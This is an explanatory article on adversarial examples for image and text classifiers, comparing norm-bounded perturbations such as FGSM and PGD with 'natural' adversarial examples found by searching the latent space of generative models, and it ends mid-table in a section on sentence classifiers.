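# Natural adversarial examples made with generative models, compared with norm-bounded perturbations

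## What is an adversarial example, and what does a generative model do?

An adversarial example is an input that causes a machine-learning model to make a mistake but gives people no trouble. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) traces the practice to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues altered e-mails so that spam filters let them through. The name appeared about ten years later, after Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small to see could alter the output of an image-recognition network. Much of the later research studied changes of this kind, called norm-bounded perturbations, whose size stays below a fixed limit. Researchers can also use a generative model, which produces new images or sentences, and search its outputs for an image that looks like ordinary data but that the recognition network gets wrong.

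*Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017) presents two altered versions of a handwritten 5 from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale scans of digits. The target was LeNet, an early neural network for reading digits, which labelled 98.71% of the MNIST test images correctly. In one version, noise covers the image and the 5 looks eroded. In the other, which has no noise, a generative model has redrawn the digit with a paler vertical stroke, and LeNet labels it a 3. The comparison is slightly unfair to the noise method, whose results, as Zhao and colleagues admit, depend heavily on how strong the noise is. Still, an observer can learn almost nothing from the noise about what went wrong, while the pale stroke suggests that LeNet depends on that stroke to tell a 5 from a 3.

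### Classifiers and their boundaries

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. An MNIST image is 28 by 28 pixels, represented as a list of 784 numbers, each between 0 (blank) and 1 (full ink). The classifier computes a score for each of the ten digits and returns the digit with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the two highest scores, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin is zero. An attack on a correctly classified image must move it across that boundary without changing its correct label. In practice, the correct label is the one people give, usually called the oracle label.

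Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the correct label gets a low score. Attacks keep the parameters fixed and change the image to increase the same loss.

### Measuring a change

A norm measures the size of a change to an image as a single number. For example, if a four-pixel image changes from (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4) to (0.3, 0.4, 1.0, 0.5), each pixel value goes up or down by 0.1. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel, here 0.1. The l-2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, here √0.04, or 0.2.

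If we instead raise only the first pixel of the original image by 0.2, the l-2 norm is still 0.2, but the l-infinity norm doubles to 0.2. An l-infinity limit of 0.1 therefore allows the change to all four pixels but not the change to one, while an l-2 limit of 0.2 allows both. Researchers write the limit as ε and call the set of all inputs within ε of the original a norm ball. For colour photographs they usually state ε in steps of 1/255, because an ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255.

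### Two attacks

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which produced the noisy 5. It works in one pass:

1. Compute the loss for the image and its correct label.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, that is, how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, plus or minus.
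4. Move every pixel by ε in the direction of its sign, and clip any value that leaves the valid range.

The formula is x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL). If the gradient for the four-pixel image is (3, −1, 2, 0.5) and ε is 0.1, the method gives the altered image above, (0.3, 0.4, 1.0, 0.5), and the loss rises by roughly 0.1 × (3 + 1 + 2 + 0.5) = 0.65. With hundreds or thousands of pixels, the small contributions add up to a large increase in the loss. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues got one network to misclassify 89.4% of the altered test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. In their best-known example, GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network of the time, labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change of 0.007 per pixel, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

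A single step assumes that the loss keeps rising at the same rate all the way to the edge of the ball, which it often does not. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. It starts from a random point inside the ball. If a step leaves the ball, PGD moves the image back to the nearest point inside. With an l-infinity limit of 0.1, a pixel that started at 0.5 must stay between 0.4 and 0.6. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, with ε = 0.3. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but the final losses were nearly the same. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better, which is why PGD became a common way to test defences.

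Both methods need the gradients of the victim model, the classifier to be fooled. An attacker without access to them can build the example on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers to the victim. Transferred attacks are somewhat weaker. Mądry and colleagues trained a defended network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network kept 50.0% accuracy when seven-step PGD used the network's own gradients, and 64.2% when the gradients came from a separately trained copy.

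A related attack, DeepFool, looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its label. It approximates the nearby decision boundaries by flat surfaces, steps to the closest one, and repeats until the label changes. The length of the total change estimates how far the image was from the boundary. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that DeepFool's changes were about five times smaller than those of the fast gradient sign method on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and ten times smaller on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

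### Why researchers chose a norm bound

To count a classifier's output on an altered image as a mistake, the experimenter must know the image's correct label. A small enough change cannot alter the label, so the experimenter can copy it from the original image without anyone looking at the new one. This makes it possible to attack thousands of test images, or to generate new adversarial examples at every step of training, without paying annotators. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as a process in which "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points" replaces a human.

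Goodfellow and colleagues first justified the l-infinity norm by the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards every difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range, so a classifier should not respond to such a difference. But researchers soon used much larger limits. An ε of 0.25 on MNIST is about 64 brightness levels out of 255, and anyone can see the noise. Goodfellow and colleagues defended this value because MNIST pixels are essentially ink or no ink, and people can easily read the noisy digits. Mądry and colleagues point out that ε also has an upper limit, because an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey, which has no correct label. Copying the original image's label to the perturbed image therefore still depends on human judgement, but someone makes that judgement once per dataset, when choosing ε, rather than once per image.

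*Imperceptibility* is the stricter condition that people cannot tell the altered image from the original. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) treats it as the common assumption behind norm-bounded attacks and defences. People can plainly see changes as large as the MNIST limits allow, though the image's correct label stays the same.

The bound excludes any change that is large in pixels but trivial to a person. Shifting a digit two pixels to the left changes many pixels from full ink to blank, a distance of nearly 1 in the l-infinity norm, yet people still see the same digit. The bound suits text even less, because words are discrete and faint noise can't be added to a sentence. Removing the bound allows all these cases, but then we can no longer assume that a changed input keeps its original label. Someone has to check that the 5 with the pale stroke is still a 5.

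### Defences inside the norm ball

For each batch of images, adversarial training attacks the current network and then updates its parameters to lower the loss on the worst perturbations the attack can find. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and perturbed images equal weight, and their network's error on fast-gradient-sign examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The weakness of this version was its one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues found that with large ε, networks trained this way had no resistance to PGD, so they trained on PGD examples instead. In 2017, their networks' accuracy under their strongest attack was 89.3% on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and 45.8% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. These results don't guarantee robustness, since a better attack could reduce accuracy on perturbed images further.

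A certified defence proves that no change below a stated size can alter a given prediction. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods into families. Verification encodes the network as constraints for a solver, which is exact but very slow for large networks. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote, which gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. Lipschitz-bounded networks have a built-in limit L on how fast their scores can change as the input changes. In the l-2 norm, the prediction then cannot change within a distance of margin/(L√2), so with L = 1 a margin of 0.5 guarantees a radius of about 0.35. Without a known L, a large margin does not guarantee a large radius. In the paper's example of one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary network's margin drops from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07,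 while a Lipschitz-bounded network certifies a radius of about 0.24. A certificate guarantees only that a prediction is stable, so if the network misclassifies an image, it gives the same wrong answer everywhere within the certified radius.

Nearly a decade after PGD training was introduced, defending against norm-bounded perturbations is still an unsolved problem, even on small images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the 186 defended models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. RobustBench tests each model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The table lists the most robust model for each dataset under an l-infinity bound, next to the best ordinary model.

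| Dataset and limit | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on clean images | Best ordinary model, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The newest entries on the leaderboard date from 2024, so progress since then has been slow or has gone unrecorded. Raising scores by adding computing power seems to require a very large increase. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 model that reached 74% after more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations of training. The scaling law fitted to such models levels off near 90%, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations.

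Certified results cover smaller perturbations. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) certified 81.7% of CIFAR-10 test images and 41.2% of ImageNet's at an l-2 radius of 36/255. At a radius of 1, the certified share on ImageNet was 22.4%. The CIFAR-10 figure is not comparable with the leaderboard's lower one, because moving each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values by 8/255 produces an l-2 change about twelve times as large as 36/255.

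### Generators and latent vectors

The 74% model achieved its score partly by training on 300 million images made by a generative model. Here, a *generator* is any model that turns a vector of numbers, sometimes together with a class name or a text prompt, into an image or a sentence. The vector is called the latent vector, and the space of all such vectors is the latent space.

Almost every possible list of 784 numbers looks like static, and the lists that look like digits occupy a small part of the space, called the data manifold. Serban and colleagues describe the usual assumption that moving along the part of the manifold that belongs to one digit rotates or shifts that digit, while moving to another part can change which digit it is. A generator approximates this manifold, so a step in latent space should lead to another plausible digit, perhaps with a thicker or paler stroke, whereas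 a step in pixel space nearly always leads off the manifold into noise. Latent distance, the distance between two latent vectors, can therefore be small for two images whose pixels differ a great deal. This works less well with a poor generator, which also produces smudges that aren't digits.

Zhao and colleagues used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two competing networks. The generator turns random latent vectors, of 64 numbers each for MNIST, into images. The critic receives both real and generated images and is trained to score the two groups differently, while the generator is trained to close the gap between the scores. Neither network needs labels. "Adversarial" in the name refers to the contest between the two networks, not to adversarial examples.

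Diffusion models also generate images, but they do it by removing noise step by step. In training, a program adds random noise to real images, from a trace to so much that nothing else remains, and a network learns to predict the noise in each one. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the predicted noise, often for dozens of steps, until a clean picture is left. The starting noise plays the role of the latent vector. Many diffusion models work on a compressed code instead of on pixels, and a separate network turns the finished code into an image. A text prompt can steer every step, so a user can ask for a particular object in a particular setting. An attacker can therefore alter the starting noise, the prompt, or any of the denoising steps.

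### Inversion

A generator turns a latent vector into an image. Editing an existing photograph or digit requires inversion, which means finding a latent vector from which the generator reproduces that image. One way is to start from a guess and adjust the vector by gradient descent until the output resembles the image. With a diffusion model, one can run the denoising steps backwards, from the image to the noise that would have produced it.

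Zhao and colleagues trained a separate network, the inverter, to find an image's latent vector in a single pass. Its loss has two parts. The first inverts a real image, regenerates it, and penalises any difference from the original. The second generates an image from a random latent vector, inverts that image, and penalises any difference from the starting vector. This second part keeps the inverter's outputs in the region of latent space from which the generator learned to draw. Regeneration is seldom perfect, so the image can differ slightly from the original even before any attempt to fool a classifier. To make the 5 with the pale stroke, Zhao and colleagues inverted the original digit, made small changes to the 64 numbers in its latent vector, and had the generator draw the results.

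## Which misclassified inputs count as natural adversarial examples?

The 5 with the pale stroke is a natural adversarial example in Zhao and colleagues' sense because a generator drew it and it looks like handwriting. A year earlier, *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (Rozsa, Günther and colleagues, 2016) had used the name for photographs that a network gets wrong but would get right after an imperceptible change. About 73% of the training photographs that the paper's face-attribute networks misclassified were of this kind. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) uses the name for real, unmodified images that a classifier gets wrong. A finding about one of these groups need not hold for the others.

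### Changed predictions and wrong predictions

Let x be the original input, x′ the new one, f the classifier and o the oracle label. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three tests of a successful attack in the literature:

- *Prediction change*: f(x′) ≠ f(x). The classifier gives the new input a different label from the original.
- *Corrupted instance*: f(x′) ≠ o(x). The new prediction differs from the correct label of the original.
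- *Error region*: f(x′) ≠ o(x′). The new prediction differs from the correct label of the new input.

The tests agree when the classifier labels x correctly and the change preserves the correct label, but they can disagree otherwise. Suppose a classifier labels a 5 correctly, an edit turns the digit into a real 3, and the classifier labels it 3. The edited image counts as adversarial under the first two tests, even though the classifier is right both times. Only the error-region test excludes it, so Diochnos and colleagues recommend that test. It is also the hardest to apply. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) calls it "typically not measurable", since perturbed inputs usually come without labels, and uses the corrupted-instance test instead.

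Zhao and colleagues use prediction change. With G for the generator and I for the inverter, their definition is:

x* = G(z*), where z* minimises ‖z − I(x)‖ subject to f(G(z)) ≠ f(x)

The formula selects, from all the latent vectors whose images get a different label from the original, the one closest to the original's own latent vector. It contains no human label, so the method works on unlabelled data, but a changed prediction isn't necessarily a mistake. In an experiment on photographs of churches and towers, the classifier was right on only 71.3% of test images. On the other 28.7%, a changed prediction would be a correction, as long as the picture still showed the same kind of building. Sometimes the picture changed too much for that. To move the prediction from "church" to "tower", the generator sharpened roofs and narrowed buildings, but it also turned a tree into a tower, which makes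 the new label hard to call a mistake.

### Definitions with and without a norm bound

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, put the oracle label into the definition. Let T be a set of test images and O the set of all images that look realistic to people, which are the only ones the oracle labels. Their two sets are:

- Perturbation-based: A_p = {x′ ∈ O : for some x ∈ T, ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x) = o(x) = o(x′) ≠ f(x′)}
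- Unrestricted: A_u = {x′ ∈ O : f(x′) ≠ o(x′)}

A member of A_p must be misclassified and lie close to a test image that has the same correct label and that the classifier gets right. Under these conditions, the three tests of Diochnos and colleagues agree. A_u requires only misclassification, so it contains all of A_p. It also contains every misclassified photograph, because its definition does not require a generator or an attacker.

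Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, use three sets. I_N is the set of natural images and I_U the set of all allowable inputs:

- Natural: A_N = {x ∈ I_N : f(x) ≠ o(x)}
- Constrained: A_C = {x + δ : x ∈ I_N, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, f(x + δ) ≠ o(x + δ)}
- Unconstrained: A_U = {x ∈ I_U : f(x) ≠ o(x)}

Here A_N ⊆ A_C ⊆ A_U. A natural error, meaning an unmodified real input that the classifier gets wrong, belongs to the constrained set A_C because δ = 0 satisfies any bound. Under the definition of Song and colleagues, the same photograph belongs to A_p only if a correctly classified test image with the same label lies within ε of it, which hardly ever happens with two separate photographs. A defence that emptied A_p would therefore make the classifier stable around the test images it already gets right, but could leave its ordinary test errors in place. To empty A_C, a defence would have to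 remove every error on natural images.

If natural images are those that occur without anyone making them, no generated image can belong to A_N. Collins and colleagues describe natural adversarial samples as "perturbation-free and naturally occurring", so images from their own diffusion method can resemble these samples but can't be among them. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) also defines natural adversarial examples as real-world samples, although its own adversarial images are generated. According to *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025), researchers who search latent spaces came to call their results "natural", while another group works on perceptual constraints for "unrestricted" examples.

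Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, give "unrestricted" a much narrower meaning. They start from an original image x that has exactly one correct label, which the classifier gets right, and a transformation that no norm bound on the pixels describes. The result x′ must then meet three conditions:

1. *Semantic preservation*: argmax P(y | x′) = argmax P(y | x), where P(y | x) is the share of annotators who give x the label y. The most common human label stays the same.
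2. *Attack success*: f(x′) differs from that label.
3. *Imperceptibility within a tolerance*: |E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ, where R is a person's rating of how modified an image looks. Fazlija and colleagues set Δ to 0.2.

The definition requires an original image, so it excludes images made from scratch, which Song and colleagues introduced the term "unrestricted" to describe. It also excludes norm-bounded changes, which A_u includes, though an attack may still limit latent distance. The imperceptibility condition is hard to meet. All six attacks that Fazlija and colleagues tested in their human study failed it.

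### Three meanings of "natural"

Much of this disagreement comes from the word "natural", which can mean that an input is likely under the data distribution, that it looks plausible to a viewer, or that nobody has modified it. An input can have any of these properties without the others.

The photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues collected are unmodified, and people label roughly 90% of them correctly, but they are not typical of ImageNet. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in a neural network's features, is about 50 between this collection and ImageNet's test set, compared with about 1 between ImageNet's own validation and test sets. A PGD image with a small ε looks plausible, but a camera would almost never record that pattern of noise. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs may look odd to a viewer today because of their low resolution and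 uneven lighting, but they are typical of the data. For this reason, Fazlija and colleagues compare an altered image with the collection it came from, not with an ideal photograph.

Zhao and colleagues wanted their examples to be likely and plausible. They describe the examples as lying on the data manifold and ask whether a generated digit looks "like something a person would write". Their formula enforces this only indirectly, by requiring the image to come from the generator. It has no term for how probable the image is.

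*Likely* can be written into the definition. *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (2023) treats an attack as sampling from a product of two distributions:

p(x′) ∝ exp(−c · L(x′, y)) · exp(−D(x, x′))

L is small when the classifier gives x′ the wrong label y that the attacker wants, c sets how much L counts, and D is the distance from the original image x. If D is the squared l-2 distance, the second factor, e⁻ᴰ, is a Gaussian centred on x, so an image at distance 2 gets about a twentieth of the weight of one at distance 1 (e⁻⁴ against e⁻¹). The method replaces this Gaussian with a generative model fine-tuned on the original image, which can give a large but ordinary change more weight than faint noise. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) explains that choosing the distribution amounts to choosing the distance. Using a generative model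 is an alternative to dropping the bound altogether, but the weight is still a model's estimate, and a high weight does not prove that the image has kept its true label.

### Hard cases

An image from a generator can also be norm-bounded. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduces AdvGAN, in which a network takes an image x and produces a perturbation G(x), giving the adversarial example x + G(x). The training loss has three parts. The first two reward fooling the victim model and fooling a second network trained to distinguish x + G(x) from real images. The third, max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c), penalises perturbations larger than a chosen size c. In the experiments, Xiao and colleagues also kept every pixel change within 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The follow-up, *AdvGAN++* (Mangla, Jandial and colleagues, 2019), is closer to a generator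 in the usual sense, since it turns a random vector and the image's internal features into a whole new image, but its definition still requires the result to stay within ε of the original.

The table applies the four definitions to an AdvGAN output and five other cases. The shark example comes from Collins and colleagues, who imagine a classifier that has learned to recognise sharks by the ocean around them. The noise image is like those Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune reported in 2015, which people can't recognise but networks label with high confidence.

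| Input | Song and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Collins and colleagues | Fazlija and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD image, within ε of a correctly classified photograph | Yes, perturbation-based | No, it did not come from a generator | Yes, constrained | No, the change is norm-bounded |
| Redrawn 5 that three people in five read as a 5, two as a 3, and the classifier as a 3 | Yes, by majority vote | Yes | Yes, if the oracle answers 5 | Only if the edit is imperceptible |
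| Recoloured photograph of an object people still recognise | Yes, unrestricted | Only if a generator recoloured it | Yes, unconstrained | Only if the edit is imperceptible |
| Misclassified real photograph of a shark on sand | Yes, unrestricted | No, there is no earlier prediction to change | Yes, natural and therefore constrained | No, there is no transformation |
| Noise that the classifier labels with confidence | No, it has no oracle label | No, it did not come from a generator | Yes, unless the oracle picks the same label | No, there is no original |
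| AdvGAN output within ε | Yes, perturbation-based | No, the network drew only the perturbation | Yes, constrained | No, the change is norm-bounded |

The definition of Collins and colleagues handles the noise image poorly. Their oracle must assign a class to every allowable input, including static, so a forced guess counts as the correct label. Song and colleagues avoid this by restricting the oracle to realistic images, and they gave their human raters an "N/A" button for all other images.

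The redrawn 5 passes a majority vote but would fail a rule requiring unanimity. It also meets the semantic-preservation condition of Fazlija and colleagues, because 5 is still the most common answer. They require a single correct label for the original image but not for the altered one.

It is clearer to call the shark photograph a natural error and to keep "generated natural adversarial example" for an ordinary-looking image that a generative model made or edited and that still has its intended label. The AdvGAN output is a norm-bounded perturbation, like the PGD image, even though a generative model produced it.

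### The argument for dropping the bound

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that the norm bound describes almost no real attacker. For them, an adversarial example is any input that someone has designed to cause a mistake, and the limits on it should come from what that person needs. They distinguish five levels of freedom:

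- *Indistinguishable perturbation*: the change must be imperceptible. Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing real case.
- *Content-preserving perturbation*: someone who illegally streams a boxing match may crop or refilm the video, as long as viewers can still enjoy it.
- *Non-suspicious input*: a person banned from a building may wear any disguise that the guards find unremarkable.
- *Content-constrained input*: a spammer may create an image from scratch, provided it delivers the advertisement.
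- *Unconstrained input*: a thief with a stolen phone may show its camera anything.

More than fifty papers on defences assumed that the attacker receives a random test image and may alter it only within a norm bound ε. Many cited a subtly altered stop sign as the danger. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could simply knock the sign over.

In a test set attack, the attacker submits unmodified images and waits for an error. Some defences make this attack more likely to succeed. It would succeed more than twice as often against the defended CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues as against the same design with ordinary training.

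A larger ε would not solve the problem. Gilmer and colleagues attacked Mądry's defended MNIST network by changing only background pixels, away from the strokes of the digit. The network's accuracy fell to 0%, though anyone could still read the digits. The changes were so large that a norm ball of that size would also contain images of other digits, so no single label would be correct for the whole ball. In a cruder attack, they drew a random line across the image, and half the time they found an error within about six tries.

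Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this. He thought the share of inputs a model gets wrong matters less for security than whether an attacker can find the errors easily, repeat them and use them against other models. The fast gradient sign method finds such errors predictably, even though its outputs occupy a tiny part of the input space. He also defended small perturbations as a subject for basic research. The case against the bound is therefore strongest where a paper claims to protect a real system, and Gilmer and colleagues explicitly allow for other reasons to study it.

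### A contest without a bound, and the cost of checking labels

Two months later, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image. The task was to tell birds from bicycles. A defending model could output "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", but it had to classify at least 80% of a private set of clean images correctly, so it could not win by always abstaining. Attackers could inspect the model's code and parameters. To break the model, they needed one image that every human judge labelled an unambiguous bird and the model confidently classified as a bicycle, or the reverse. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize pool.

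Before opening the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks: two kinds of norm-bounded perturbation, and shifts and rotations. On the leaderboard in the contest's code repository, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, an undefended ImageNet-trained network scored 92.2% against the shifts and rotations but 1.6% against the l-infinity attack. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a defence that scored 100% on every test. These scores exclude the fifth of the images on which each model was least confident.

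In April 2020 the organisers wrote that they were verifying this entry and preparing the full contest. A copy of the repository page at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, still carried that notice in October 2024 and listed the last change as September 2020. The full contest seems never to have opened. The perfect score shows only that a model can resist three attacks its designers knew in advance, and Brown and colleagues had expected some warm-up defences to fail against other attacks. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a later contest without a norm bound.

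The unanimous vote was needed because an arbitrary image has no nearby test image whose label could be copied. Human judgement is slow, so the rules limited each team to ten attacks a day. Song and colleagues paid five people to label each generated image and took the majority answer. When they first tried this procedure on ordinary MNIST digits, the majority matched the official label 99.6% of the time. That result shows that the raters were careful, but not how well they would agree on a digit that a generator has pushed towards another class.

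A model can do the checking more cheaply. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) applies the term "natural adversarial example" to edited photographs. It uses a multimodal language model to compare each successful edit with its original and reject the edit if the main subject has changed. The same model also proposes the edits, so it may overlook a change of subject that its own instructions caused.

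## How are they found by searching the latent space of a GAN?

Zhao and colleagues define their examples by the smallest latent change that gives an image a different label, and they search for it by trial and error. The search uses only the label the classifier returns, so it works even on a random forest, a group of decision trees that vote on the answer and have no gradients to follow.

A toy example in their appendix shows why the choice of search space matters. The data lie along a curve in a plane, and the decision boundary is a horizontal line that cuts across the curve. From a point on the curve, the shortest way over the line is straight up, into a region that contains no data. A search in latent space can move only along the curve, so it has to go farther to cross the line, but it ends at a point that could be real data.

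### From an image to its latent vector

Zhao and colleagues first train the generator G on 60,000 MNIST images. They then train the inverter I by minimising its two-part loss, which in symbols is:

E‖G(I(x)) − x‖ + λ · E[D(z, I(G(z)))]

E is the average over real images x in the first term and over random latent vectors z in the second. The first term penalises errors in the redrawn image, and the second penalises errors in the recovered vector. For images, D is the l-2 distance and λ is 1. If the generator draws an image from (0.5, −1.0) and the inverter returns (0.8, −0.6), the error for that image in the second term is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.

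A poor inversion starts the search in the wrong place. Zhao and colleagues got better examples when they adjusted the vector the inverter produced while keeping the generator fixed. They also had to balance the capacities of the generator, the critic and the inverter to keep training from collapsing.

### Searching outwards

The basic search has five steps:

1. Invert the image x to get its latent vector, z′ = I(x).
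2. Draw N random vectors whose distance from z′ lies between 0 and Δr.
3. Generate an image from each vector and ask the classifier for its label.
4. If every label matches the label of x, move out to the next shell, between Δr and 2Δr, and continue in this way.
5. In the first shell that produces a different label, keep the vector closest to z′ and return its image.

Suppose latent vectors have only two numbers, the image is a 5, z′ is (0.6, −0.2), Δr is 0.5 and N is 4. The classifier labels all four images from the first shell and all four from the second as "5". In the third shell, at distances between 1.0 and 1.5 from z′, it labels two images as "3". One comes from (1.4, 0.7), whose distance from z′ is √(0.8² + 0.9²), or about 1.20. The other comes from (−0.6, −0.7), whose distance is 1.30. The search returns the image from (1.4, 0.7) because it is closer.

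For real images, Zhao and colleagues set Δr to 0.01 and N to 5,000. At these settings, finding an example at a distance of 1.61 means searching 161 shells and generating about 800,000 images.

Their faster version starts with a wide range and shrinks it. Take the same 5, with an upper limit of 4 and Δr now set to 0.2:

1. Sample distances from 0 to 4. The closest vector that changes the label is at 2.1, which becomes the new upper limit.
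2. Sample from 0 to 2.1. The closest is now at 1.4.
3. Sample from 0 to 1.4 and find nothing. Raise the lower limit to the midpoint, 0.7, so that the next samples fall in a narrower band.
4. Sample from 0.7 to 1.4 and find a vector at 1.2. Reset the lower limit to 0.
5. Find nothing between 0 and 1.2, then nothing above 0.6 or above 0.9. The lower limit rises to 1.05, and the remaining gap is smaller than Δr.
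6. Check inwards from 1.2 in shells of width 0.2. If a shell contains a closer vector, continue from there. After a set number of empty shells in a row, stop and return the best vector found.

This version ran about four times as fast and gave similar results. Both versions sample at random, so they may miss a closer vector, and the distance they return is only an upper bound on the true minimum. The gap seems to matter in practice. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models*, ran a version of PGD in latent space and found perceptually smaller changes than Zhao and colleagues reported. However, their search needs the classifier's gradients, so it could not attack a random forest.

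### Digits, churches and towers

Zhao and colleagues attacked LeNet and a less accurate digit classifier, a random forest of five trees (90.45% on test images, against LeNet's 98.71%). The generated examples that fooled the random forest usually looked closer to the original digits than those that fooled LeNet. In one case, thickening the bottom stroke slightly and thinning the one above it was enough to fool a third classifier, a simple neural network.

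The photographs of churches and towers were harder. The GAN was trained on 64-by-64-pixel images, about 126,000 from each class, and its latent vectors had 128 numbers. In one result, the classifier changed its label for a picture of the Eiffel Tower to "church" after the generator narrowed the tower and replaced a woman with a building, a change of object like the earlier one from tree to tower. Because this classifier was already often wrong, such pictures are weak evidence of which features it relied on.

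### Latent distance as a measure of robustness

The search also returns the latent distance from the original to the nearest adversarial example found. Zhao and colleagues proposed using the average of this distance to compare classifiers without labelled data. Over 100 test digits, the mean distance was 1.24 for the random forest and 1.61 for LeNet, and LeNet had the larger distance on 78% of the digits. Both means are small compared with the distance between two random vectors of 64 standard normal numbers, which is typically about 11.

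They then trained networks with one hidden layer of between 2 and 1,024 neurons, and the mean distance rose along with test accuracy. Distance and accuracy were also strongly correlated across 80 classifiers that differed in layer size, regularisation and amount of training data. They concluded that the method can evaluate a classifier automatically, even on unlabelled data.

The search stops whenever the classifier's label changes, even if the change is correct. Suppose that, in a certain direction, a 5 turns into a real 3 at a distance of 2.0. A perfect classifier changes its label exactly there and scores 2.0. A classifier that makes a mistake at 1.2 scores 1.2, which correctly ranks it as less robust. But a classifier that keeps outputting "5" until 2.6 scores 2.6, higher than the perfect one, although it is wrong about every image between 2.0 and 2.6. A program that always outputs "5"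 would do best, since the search would never end. A larger distance therefore means more robustness only up to the point where the correct label changes, and a person has to find that point.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge part of this, writing that large latent changes sometimes produced images that seemed to belong to another class, and that noise has the same problem when ε is large. They argue that the ranking still held because this happened with classifiers that needed much larger changes anyway. That is reasonable for the classifiers they tested, which mostly made errors before the digit had changed. The argument is less useful for comparing two very accurate classifiers, where most of the distance may reflect how far apart the digits themselves are.

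A smaller problem is that reconstructing the image may be enough to change the classifier's label, in which case the distance is close to zero before the search begins. Buzhinsky and colleagues therefore measure accuracy on reconstructed images separately, as a baseline.

Their study is also the best check on what latent distance measures. They compared five classifiers on each of three image tasks, some trained normally and some trained to resist norm-bounded perturbations. Robustness in latent space correlated with accuracy on clean images but showed no association with robustness to norm-bounded perturbations. Still, for the networks trained against small perturbations, the nearest latent examples were further from the original in pixels and looked more different. Latent distance is therefore a rough substitute for test accuracy when labels are unavailable, but it gives little information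 about how a classifier would respond to PGD.

### Searching for sentences

Faint noise cannot be added to a sentence, but the sentence's latent vector can change by any amount, as long as a generator turns the result back into words. Zhao and colleagues used an autoencoder, in which one network turns a sentence into a list of 300 numbers and another turns the list back into a sentence. Their generator produces these lists from latent vectors of 100 numbers. They trained the system on English sentences of up to ten words. In the search, they drew 100 samples per shell.

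Small steps in the latent space produced related sentences, though not always with the same meaning. For example, "Some dogs are running on a deserted beach" became "Some dogs are running on a grassy field". In one variant of another sentence, a man playing an electric guitar on stage became a man playing with an elephant.

In the first task, textual entailment, a classifier takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). The search changed only the hypothesis. One of the three classifiers averages the word vectors, another is an LSTM, which processes the words in order, and the third is a TreeLSTM, which follows the sentence's grammatical structure.

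| Classifier | Test accuracy | Mean latent distance | Share of sentences where its distance was largest |
|---|---|---|---|
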